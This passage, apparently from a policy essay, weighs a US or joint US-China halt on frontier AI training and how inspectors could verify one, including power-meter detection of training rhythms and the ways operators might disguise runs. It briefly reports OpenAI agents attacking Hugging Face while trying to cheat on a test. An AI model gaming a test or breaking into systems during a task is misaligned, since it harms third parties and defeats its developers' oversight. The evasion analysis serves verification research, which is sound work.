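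None of these figures would cover a unilateral halt of several years. Scher and colleagues say that even a joint American and Chinese halt, without enforcement elsewhere, would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. The worry about losing to China is right for a long halt, unless China stops too, but for a short one it depends on uncertain calculations.

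### Security reasons for stopping

The argument for continuing depends on the assumption that a country that trains the strongest model will control it. OpenAI did not control the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, even though they were its own models running on its own test. A defence ministry would normally treat an attack on a domestic company as a security matter even if nobody had ordered it, whoever built the attacker. If a much stronger swarm of agents attacked power companies or banks, it would matter little that the model was American. Barnett argues more generally that a catastrophically dangerous AI would threaten every country, wherever it was developed.

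The winner also has to keep the model from being stolen. A spy who copied its weights could wipe out a lead that had cost tens of billions of dollars, and training the model sooner would then have given a rival the model sooner. Anthropic's conduct gives some support to this worry. According to 杨, it has moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January 2027, partly to protect its weights better, and has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. The fixes are reassuring, but the number of flaws at a leading developer is a concern.

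A rival that is falling behind may also attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state which saw another approaching dominance would try to sabotage the other's AI projects, starting with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide and harder to defend. In the game, continuing alone would then bring an attack instead of a lead worth 4, so a country might prefer to halt even if it cared nothing about accidents.

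This threat could keep both countries cautious, as nuclear weapons did, or it could start a war. The threat depends on whether each government can see how close the other is, which is hard while companies keep their newest models to themselves. Barnett mentions force for a different purpose, as a last resort against a country that broke an agreed limit. He also warns that a conflict between the United States and China would make talks on restraint unworkable and could increase the pressure to build stronger AI.

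The most obvious objection to these arguments is that if rogue models threaten national security, a Chinese one is at least as dangerous as an American one, and halting American training does nothing about it. This is a strong objection to a unilateral halt but a much weaker one to a joint halt. People who raise it should want the Chinese government to fear rogue models too, and an American government that publicly calls the danger imaginary does not help persuade China that it is real.

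Governments have restricted AI for security reasons many times, mostly to keep it from foreigners. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. AsiaOne reports that on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in China, the Commerce Department tightened those limits again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best that China could buy with a licence. Orders like these slow a rival, so they are consistent with the argument for staying ahead.

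Even officials who want to win the AI race can regard an American model as a security problem, which no wartime official had to do with a domestic gold mine. In June, Trump issued an executive order that set up voluntary government tests of American models' hacking ability, and officials used an export-control letter against models built by Anthropic. Neither action was a general halt on training.

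### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to set up an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due in November. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

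No item limited training or any other AI development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Xi said the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026).

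If a swarm of American agents broke into Chinese systems while trying to cheat on a test, Beijing would have good reason to suspect a deliberate attack. A quick, believable explanation through the incident channel could prevent retaliation. But the channel would do little to show either country whether the other was still training, so it barely raises *q*.

### The Shenzhen meeting in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Their public positions still differed widely. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper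 innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

Xi's position sounds closer to the safety advocates' view, but it commits China to very little. A government can insist on human control while continuing to train AI models, as most frontier companies do. The country in second place also gives up less by recommending restraint, especially when the leading country has already rejected it.

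Bessent described the most specific result the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no AI should launch a major military operation by itself. By 28 November, neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

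Bessent added that the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI. That is probably why the two leaders could reach it. It restricts how armed forces use a model, so both countries could comply while training new models as fast as their chips allowed. An agreement to halt training would have to limit the competition itself.

As steps between a hotline and a halt, Barnett suggests that the two governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. This would help each judge how close the other was to something dangerous, and make later inspections easier to arrange. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust, but he doesn't think today's leaders would accept the equivalent for AI.

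Amodei now has more hope for a general slowdown than for a joint halt. He lists national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation among the means of achieving it, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). Chip controls make it safer for the United States to slow down because they protect its lead, but they also give Beijing reason to see any joint limit as another way of keeping China behind.

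Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants a global system of AI safety regulation and hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to get an agreement, 杨 reports. Trump and Xi are due to meet before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs are the main issue left over from Shenzhen.

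## What else can the chips do once training stops?

When the War Production Board closed a gold mine in 1942, it stopped producing gold, and anyone near a converted car plant could see tanks coming out. A data centre that stops training can keep running at full power, using the same chips for other work. A training halt is therefore easier to accept than a mine closure, but also easier to break.

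### One machine, many jobs

Training and inference use the same kind of arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, two to run the text forward through the model and four to work backward and correct the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass, so a chip that can train a model can also run one.

A developer uses its chips to answer customers, run its own coding agents, test ideas on small models, generate text for later models to learn from, fine-tune old models (train them a little further for some purpose) and train new ones. To move chips between these jobs, engineers mostly stop one program and start another. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns its work to different kinds of chips across several cloud companies, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). UncoverAlpha's *The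 Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* reports that when a surge of new users overwhelmed ChatGPT in March 2025, OpenAI borrowed chips from its research division to serve them.

Companies can rent their chips to others as well as put them to new uses. SpaceX now rents some of its AI capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a halt that applied only to those five would have left out most AI chips.

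Some chips are harder to switch. Companies may serve customers from small groups of chips that lack the fast links pretraining needs. Cloud companies also run some models on a developer's behalf, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. Such chips made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. Governments could also require chips that can't train models efficiently, though Barnett and colleagues think developing such chips for real use would take significant effort. The requirement wouldn't change the millions of chips already installed.

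### How the companies divide their computing

Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on research and development. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of that went to serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI gives $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, which puts the customers' share at about 40%. The two sources may divide the costs differently, so the share may not have fallen.

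Most research computing doesn't go into the final training runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' research computing bills with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. At Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies, they accounted for 12.3% and 22.6%. The companies spent the rest on running experiments, generating training text and training models they never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations chips perform than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

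Suppose a company spends 70% of its computing budget on research and a tenth of that on final runs. An order that stopped only the final runs would free 7% of its computing budget, or 16% at MiniMax's ratio. An order that stopped all large runs would free somewhat more, because it would also cover large models that the company never meant to release. Most of the company's chips could keep doing what they did before. Order L-208, by contrast, stopped everything at the larger gold mines except upkeep.

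### Cheaper to accept, easier to break

Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, by Forlini's account. If it had to switch off all its chips for ninety days, it would lose roughly a quarter's revenue and still owe much of the rent on them. If it had to stop only training, revenue would continue and might even rise for a while, since the company could use the freed chips to serve more customers. A training-only halt therefore has a lower cost *C* in the earlier formula for when a halt is worthwhile. Barnett would leave existing models in use partly for political reasons, because people who depend on AI would resist losing it.

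Investors might still object strongly to a halt. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its models improve their successors, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If so, a halt would hurt Anthropic more by preventing future models than by reducing current sales.

Permitting inference keeps the chips powered, cooled, linked and staffed, which makes a training halt easier to break. A developer with a saved checkpoint could probably resume training within hours, whereas a mine owner who wanted to defy the gold order needed a crew underground. The developer could also use only some of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At the rate assumed in the earlier examples, 5% of that could perform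 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days while the other 95% served customers.

A government that didn't trust its monitoring could have the chips disconnected or powered off and invite a rival's inspectors to check. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would also end income from inference. Officials may therefore be unable to design a halt that companies will tolerate and a rival government will believe.

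### Progress without large training runs

Most proposals to halt training use a compute threshold. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. This limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

A fixed threshold gets weaker with time, because researchers keep finding better training methods and better data. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *k* each year, then after *t* years it is

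original computation ÷ *k*ᵗ.

Barnett cites estimates of *k* from 3 to 60. The table starts with a model that needs exactly 10²⁴ operations on the day the halt begins. It also gives the training time on 16 H100s, the largest group of chips the treaty would allow outside monitored buildings.

| Time since the halt began | Computation falls 3-fold a year | Computation falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
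| None | 10²⁴ operations, 5 years | 10²⁴ operations, 5 years |
| Six months | 5.8 × 10²³ operations, 2.9 years | 1.3 × 10²³ operations, 8 months |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10²³ operations, 7 months | 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations, 12 hours |

A developer who stayed just under the threshold would also get more from the same amount of computation over time. After six months, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what took 1.7 to 7.7 times as many operations at the start of the halt. After two years, the multiple would be 9 at the slower rate and 3,600 at the faster one. At the faster rate, a permitted run would then match a run from the start of the halt that used 36 times the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier model.

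The two-year figure for the faster rate is hard to believe. At the common ratio of twenty tokens per weight, 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations are enough to train a model with about 1.5 billion weights, compared with about 90 billion for the original. A model that small may not be able to store the larger one's knowledge. The estimates also come from years when researchers had plenty of chips for experiments and ever-stronger models to learn from. Progress would probably slow if a halt took both away, although nobody has tested this. Even at the slower rate, a two-year halt would require a falling threshold, limits on research or both. Barnett expects governments would need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months.

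Existing models can also improve without any change to their weights. A developer can let a model reason for longer before it answers, or have it try a problem several times and pick the best attempt. Both methods take more computation per answer, and a training halt would free chips to supply it. A report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But extra reasoning has limits, and Barnett notes that dangerous amounts might need large groups of chips that officials already monitor.

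The third route is to have models do AI research. Barnett writes that AI companies are racing to automate this work, and that if the companies succeed, limits aimed at human researchers would be far less effective. If an order stopped training but still let a company use its models internally, those models could keep helping to design their successors, and they would have more chips to run on because none would be needed for training.

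They would still have to test their ideas, usually by training small models. The treaty's lower threshold of 10²² operations permits many such tests. A thousand H100s could finish a run of that size in about seven hours, and a tenth of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 could complete more than 50,000 of them in ninety days. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some kinds of research as well as large runs. Barnett and colleagues add that developers could include a refusal to help with such research in the rules their models follow, and they see no technological obstacle to doing so. Customers' copies might well refuse, but a developer willing to break a halt could remove the rule from its own copies.

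### Where does training begin?

The gold order required owners to stop breaking new ore, an instruction every miner understood. The closest equivalent for AI would be a ban on any computation that changes a model's weights. In principle, this ban would cleanly separate training from inference, but much of post-training consists of inference.

In reinforcement learning, generating each token of an attempt takes about two operations per weight, and learning from it takes about six. Suppose the chips reach 5% of their top speed when generating and 30% when learning. Each token then takes 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of chip time to generate and 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 to learn from, so generation takes two-thirds of the time. If the developer discards three of every four attempts before the model learns from them, generation takes 89%. These speeds are invented, but Denain and Wu also assume that chips run well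 below their pretraining speed during reinforcement learning because so much of it is inference.

During a halt, a developer could generate and grade a model's attempts at tasks without changing its weights, then update the weights on the day the halt ended. The people writing the rules would have to decide whether that was preparation or training.

| Activity | Does it change weights? | What a rule would have to settle |
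|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a new model | Yes | The size limit, and whether it applies to unfinished runs |
| Post-training an old model | Yes | Whether to add the computation already spent on that model |
| Generating attempts or training text | No | Whether this counts towards a later run that uses them |
| Small experiments | Yes | Whether there is a limit on their total |
| Averaging the weights of existing models | Yes, with very little computation | Whether the result is a new model |
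| Longer reasoning | No | Whether to limit the computation spent on one task |
| Using models for AI research | Not by itself | Which tasks count as AI research |

The question about old models matters most. If officials counted each run separately, a company could split a run of 10²⁶ operations into a little over a hundred consecutive runs, each just under the treaty's limit. Officials could prevent this by adding up all the computation ever used to train a model. But then any further training of a model already above the limit would be illegal, even to fix a dangerous flaw. Officials would need an exception for repairs, and would have to judge whether a supposed repair also made the model more capable.

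Research by models is even harder to define. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. He is wary of new regulation in general, but supporters of a ban also need to answer this question. An engineer might use the same agent to repair both the billing system and the training code. Lorica finds it more practical, at least in principle, to require developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor, but he asks who would set the standard.

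A workable rule would probably cover weight updates above a stated size and count all the computation used over a model's history, including the computation used to generate the attempts it learns from. Internal use would need a separate rule.

### What happens when the halt ends

When a mine closes, its timbers rot, its miners find other jobs and it floods if nobody runs the pumps. Chips age too, but during an AI halt newer ones would keep arriving and researchers would keep having ideas. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Anthropic alone has committed $542–567 billion to future computing and infrastructure, according to Forlini. Many of its contracts start in 2026 or 2027, so a short halt would hardly interrupt deliveries.

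If that growth continued through a ninety-day halt, developers would end up with about 27% more computing power. Better methods would make each operation 1.3 to 2.7 times as effective, on Barnett's range. Together, these gains would be equivalent to having 1.7 to 3.5 times the original computing power. After two years, the multiple would be about 60 at the slower rate of improvement in methods and about 24,000 at the faster, though the latter figure is as doubtful as the one in the bottom right of the table above.

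Opponents of a halt call this build-up an overhang. They argue that without a halt, developers would use the new chips and methods gradually and release a series of slightly better models, each giving people a chance to notice problems and adapt. During a halt, the improvements would pile up, and developers would put them all into one run once it ended. The resulting model may skip several of those steps, and could be much more dangerous than anything people had experience with.

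One reply is that a halt still delays progress even if developers later catch up, because the model they train afterward need not be stronger than the one that would have existed by then without the halt. This answers the claim that a halt brings dangerous AI sooner, but opponents worry mainly about the size of the step from one model to the next. Developers might choose smaller steps because a huge training run with untested methods can be an expensive failure. But they would also be racing each other, so it would be unwise to rely on them to do so.

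Supporters also say that companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them. That is plausible for a halt of several years. During a ninety-day halt, companies would mostly take the chips they had already ordered, but the build-up over that time would be small. The overhang is most worrying for a halt of a year or two that investors expect to end, because they would have good reason to keep paying for data centres.

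Governments could stop the build-up by halting chip production and some research along with training. Barnett and colleagues' moratorium on making new AI chips would halt production, but it would be expensive for an industry that has little to do with any particular dangerous model. The build-up also matters less if researchers use the time to make the next model safer. Chips freed from training could run safety experiments, and Amodei thinks safety researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. But an order that only stopped training wouldn't require anyone to do this research.

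The easiest remedy is to end the halt in stages. After the 737 MAX grounding, airlines had to repair the planes and retrain pilots before carrying passengers on them again. Officials could require safety tests before a developer resumed training, then gradually raise the permitted size of a training run. If they doubled it every three months, a 60-fold increase would take about eighteen months, and people could study the models trained along the way. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an emergency order would lapse after a set number of days unless the secretary of commerce renewed it, and the developer could start its largest run the next day.

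## Can an outsider tell whether chips are still training?

A training halt lets the same chips go on serving customers, so an inspector has to find out what the chips are computing, not just whether the data centre is busy. The operator may lie about this, or may just want to keep its model secret. Somebody also has to look for data centres that the inspectors haven't heard of.

### What an inspector could look at

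In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identify six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI computing: features built into chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They think these methods could eventually back one another up, but much of the technology doesn't exist yet. The table covers the kinds of evidence an inspector could collect at a known site.

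| Evidence | What it can show | What the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit | How many chips there are, and whether they are on | Cameras and seals between visits |
| Records made by the chips | What each job was, and how much computation it used | The chips' maker, and their protection against tampering |
| Traffic between chips | Whether they are exchanging the corrections that training requires | The tap, which both sides have to vet |
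| Traffic in and out of the building | Whether a finished model may have left | The tap, and the absence of any other way out |
| Power use | Whether the load has the rhythm of training | The meter and its seals |
| Staff | What the company planned, and what it hid | People's honesty and willingness to talk |

On-site inspections need the least preparation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who count a site's chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They argue that such access can often make up for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as ready to use now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspections also show little about what the chips are computing.

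The chips' own records would show the most. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could report how much computation and what data a training run used, without exposing the model. But the operator has the chips in its own building, and protecting them from tampering by a government's engineers remains an open problem. Trust in the supplier is another problem, because a Chinese inspector would have to believe a report from an American-designed chip in an American data centre.

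A network tap avoids some of this because the inspectors can help design it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that crosses a data centre's boundary. This would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out, but it wouldn't directly prevent the training. Scher and Thiergart suggest using the network to prevent training by dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry the text of customers' answers but not the much larger corrections that chips exchange in training. The inspectors would need physical access but no access to code. Better methods of distributed training would make this less effective.

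Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, and Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. A government can spy without the other government's consent, but it may be unable to show anyone else the proof of a violation it catches this way.

### Why the electricity bill isn't enough

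Inspectors could combine several of these sources in an audit. The operator would declare every job, the inspectors would rerun parts of a sample of those jobs on chips that both sides trust, and the two sides would then work out whether enough chip time is left over for a forbidden run.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, and a 90-day halt bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The site has 21.6 million chip-hours over that period. At the rate assumed in earlier examples, a forbidden run takes about 694,000 of them, or 3.2%, so inspectors would have to account for nearly 97% of the site's chip-hours to rule one out. According to Baker and colleagues, somebody still has to build the trusted chips for the reruns.

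Total energy use is a weak independent check on how much work chips are doing, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies widely with the kind of arithmetic and the chip's settings, so the same reading is consistent with very different amounts of work. They calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that an energy reading could fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do if it ran declared work at full speed. Measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips gave a worst case of 116%. (The share can exceed 100% because chips perform some kinds of operation faster than others.) Strict extra conditions, such as rerunning the declared work under known settings, reduced it to 5.9%, which is still more than the 3.2% in the example.

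### The rhythm of a training run

A power meter is better at showing what kind of work the chips are doing than how much. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) develops a test that identifies the kind of work using a single meter on a data centre's supply.

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step. They compute corrections to the weights and then exchange them, drawing more power during the computing than during the exchange. In one model of this cycle, computing takes 55–80% of the time, power falls by about 30% during the exchange, and each cycle lasts from two-thirds of a second to two seconds. The whole building's power use therefore rises and falls about once a second.

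Inference is also unsteady, but it has no regular rhythm, because customers' requests arrive at random and the software keeps adding them to the batch and removing them.

A power spectrum, which graphs how strongly a signal fluctuates at each frequency, clearly shows the difference between training and inference. Training produces a narrow peak at around one cycle a second, whereas inference produces fluctuations across a broad range of frequencies.

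A training run is harder to detect when its pace drifts, because the peak an inspector looks for changes frequency. One slow chip holds up all the others, and heat or a congested network link can change the pace for seconds to hours. A simple test that looked for a peak at one fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated runs when their pace didn't drift, but only 23% when it typically drifted by 0.4 cycles a second.

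### Following a line that drifts

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed their solution from passive sonar and from the search for gravitational waves, where researchers also have to follow a faint tone that changes pitch. Their program takes five minutes of readings and cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In every frame it measures the strength of the fluctuations in 23 narrow frequency bands, between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then scores each band by how far it stands out from the others in its frame:

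*L* = ln(strength in this band ÷ median strength of all the bands in this frame).

A path through the frames picks one band from each. The program looks for the path that stays on bright bands without jumping around too much, and reports its score:

*V* = (1/*N*) × max [ Σ *L*(*j*, *k*ⱼ) − *λ* × Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| ].

Here *N* is the number of frames, *k*ⱼ is the band that the path occupies in frame *j*, and *λ* is the penalty for moving by one band, which the researchers set at 1. The score is the total brightness along the best path, minus one point for every band it shifts, divided by the number of frames. There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but a standard shortcut finds the best one without trying them all.

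Suppose a training line is 7.4 times as strong as the median band, so *L* is 2 in all 36 frames, and it shifts by one band nine times in five minutes. Its score is (36 × 2 − 9) ÷ 36 = 1.75. The researchers set the alarm at about 0.91, which only 1% of simulated sites without a large training run exceeded. In one example with only inference, the best path was made up of bits of noise and scored 0.73.

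### How well it worked

All the meter readings were simulated. Each simulated site ran one main job, which used 90% of the peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs. The program had to classify the main job as training or inference.

When the operator did not try to hide, the program caught every run whose pace drifted by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested. An inspector would need a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Meters that filter out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so a billing meter that records usage every fifteen minutes would be useless. The required rate is still far below that of the probes researchers attach to single chips, some of which take ten million readings a second.

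The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising a training run, at 46 settings in all. At 43 of those settings, the program still detected training in at least 95% of five-minute observations. The strongest disguise they found hid training in 73% of observations.

But a frontier training run lasts for weeks, so an inspector can add up weak evidence. The researchers compared each five-minute score with 5,000 scores from simulated sites without a large training run. They calculated the share *p* of simulated scores that were at least as high, then multiplied a running total by 1 ÷ (2√*p*). They raised the alarm when the total passed 1,000. A score in the top 1% multiplies the total by 5, so five in a row are enough to raise the alarm. An average score shrinks the total by about 30%.

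With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, the test caught 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It missed the other 26 of the 200 runs and would probably never have caught 25 of them, because their evidence shrank on average instead of growing.

Disguised runs also needed 93–267% more computation than undisguised ones to reach the same quality. The 267% figure comes from a disguise that failed on every run within six hours. The one that sometimes worked needed 93% more, or 81% more after the researchers tuned its training settings. For the 26-day run used as an example throughout, 93% more computation means about 50 days on the same chips. That would be a long delay in normal business, but the run would still finish within a 90-day halt. The researchers measured these figures on a very small model with 30 million weights, and the figures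 for a frontier model could be quite different.

### False alarms at 500 sites

Suppose inspectors put meters on 500 honest data centres. This is a plausible number, since Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. If the inspectors reacted to every five-minute observation that crossed the 1% line, they would have

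500 sites × 288 observations × 0.01 = 1,440 false alarms a day.

If they instead gave each site one verdict a day at the 0.1% rate, they would have

500 sites × 0.001 = 0.5 false alarms a day,

or about 45 over a 90-day halt. A team of inspectors could follow up an alarm every other day. In the simulation, three of 2,000 sites without a large training run set off the alarm in a day, which would mean 0.75 a day across 500 sites. With so few cases to go on, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.2.

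This calculation assumes that the inspectors restart the test every morning. If they let it run continuously, the chance of ever wrongly flagging a given site would in theory stay below 0.1%. But each ordinary observation tends to lower the running total, so after a month without training a site's total would be very low, and the inspectors would be slow to detect training if it then started.

Restarting the test doesn't make one day's reading independent of the next, because a data centre has the same equipment on Tuesday as on Monday. If an honest site's power controller happens to cycle once a second, the site may set off the alarm every day, and the inspector learns little more from the third alarm than from the first. Five such sites among the 500 would produce five false alarms a day, ten times as many as the calculation predicts. If the readings were independent, an honest site would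 set off the alarm three days running only once in a billion tries, and three alarms would amount to proof.

A disguised run that escapes the test once tends to escape it again. The test would probably never catch 25 of the 26 runs that escaped, so about 12.5% of disguised runs would still be undetected after three days. If each day gave a fresh 87% chance of catching a run, only about 0.2% would be. Watching for longer therefore helps much less than it seems to, and an inspector would do better to add a different kind of evidence.

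### What could mislead the meter

Nobody has yet tried this at a real data centre. The simulated training loads are based on published descriptions of data centre behaviour, but the companies that hold detailed measurements don't release them. The researchers devised the inference loads themselves and haven't checked them against real readings, although the false-alarm rate depends on what genuine inference looks like. Testing one chip in a laboratory wouldn't settle the question either, because a single chip has no other chips to exchange results with and so barely shows the rhythm.

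Computing loads other than training can have a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested five of them, including inference requests that arrived in regular bursts and a non-AI program that repeated itself. More elaborate detectors flagged all five at least 97% of the time. An alarm therefore justifies an inspection but doesn't show that somebody broke the rules. Inspectors could keep a list of each site's known rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, although a dishonest operator might exploit it.

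Batteries are a harder problem, because a large enough one between the chips and the meter could smooth the load until no rhythm remained. Some sites may install one just to protect the electricity grid from these swings. Inspectors could move the meter to the chips' side of the battery, or meter the battery itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, the meter has to go there too.

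The method also depends on chips working in step. In asynchronous training they don't all wait for one another, and the more elaborate detectors caught between 47% and 100% of one simulated example. Google's recent work on distributed training removes some of this waiting, so the rhythm may fade even if nobody is trying to hide it. The study also didn't model reinforcement learning, in which chips spend much of their time on inference. For now, the meter is mainly useful for detecting conventional pretraining.

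### Measuring closer to the chip

Probes on individual chips have detected training on real hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. It detected at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises tested. Under the fourth, the detection rate was 48–88%, depending on the model, but an added rule raised it to at least 98%.

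Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach in November. He recorded what permitted work looks like on an H200 and flagged anything else, so the software needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings of training, disguised or not, and detected hidden bursts of training after a median of three seconds. But it can fail without warning if the original recording of permitted work isn't clean, so an inspector would have to supervise that recording closely. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with probes on 20,000 chips would have about 55,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to sample a few chips or find a way to combine the readings.

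A cheaper option is to use the counters already built into every chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) identified training with 98.2% accuracy from power, temperature, memory use and similar figures, read once a second on nine types of chip. Accuracy fell to 43–87% when training was disguised in the ways hardest to detect. The bigger weakness is that the operator could forge these figures, because its own software reports them, so the method needs tamper-proof counters that don't exist yet.

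These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024. They thought it would probably be difficult to classify chips' work from signals such as power use if a determined government was trying to prevent it, and none of the studies tested its method against such an opponent. Companies may also object to probes on their chips, because other researchers have used similar signals to work out a model's design and even its weights. A meter on the whole building, read a few times a second, presumably reveals far less.

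### Sites that nobody has declared

Inspectors can't meter a data centre they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that checks on an AI agreement are most likely to fail at such sites. Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study that used public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

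Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They estimate that about a million of the world's AI chips are unaccounted for. How much a hidden site matters depends on the rule. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach the 10²⁶ operations in the FRONTIER Act, far longer than a 90-day halt, but less than three days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴.

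### Switching the chips off

If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator can turn them off. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires this wherever other checks don't give enough assurance, and it has inspectors continually confirm that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the only reliable last resort at a known site, because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point. Barnett and colleagues also consider shutting down a data centre relatively straightforward.

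A shutdown makes inspectors' job much simpler. They no longer have to recognize training by its pattern of power use, because any large power draw is a violation. They still have to count the chips and seal the racks so that nobody moves the chips to another building. Inspecting a chip that is off reveals no secrets, so checking a company no longer conflicts with protecting its model, as it usually does.

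A shutdown ends the income from inference and takes away the machines that safety researchers need for experiments. The hardware also loses value while idle. At $500,000 for 16 H100s, 20,000 chips cost $625 million. If they stay useful for four years, 90 idle days waste about $39 million of that, not counting lost sales.

A government could reduce the cost by switching off only some of the chips. If a company needs 60% of a site to serve its customers, the government could switch off and seal the other 40%, and use meters and inspectors to monitor the rest. This would limit the amount of hidden training possible at the site and stop the company from using the sealed chips to prepare its next model. It is probably the most practical arrangement for a short halt, because it relies least on methods that nobody has tried outside a laboratory or a simulation.

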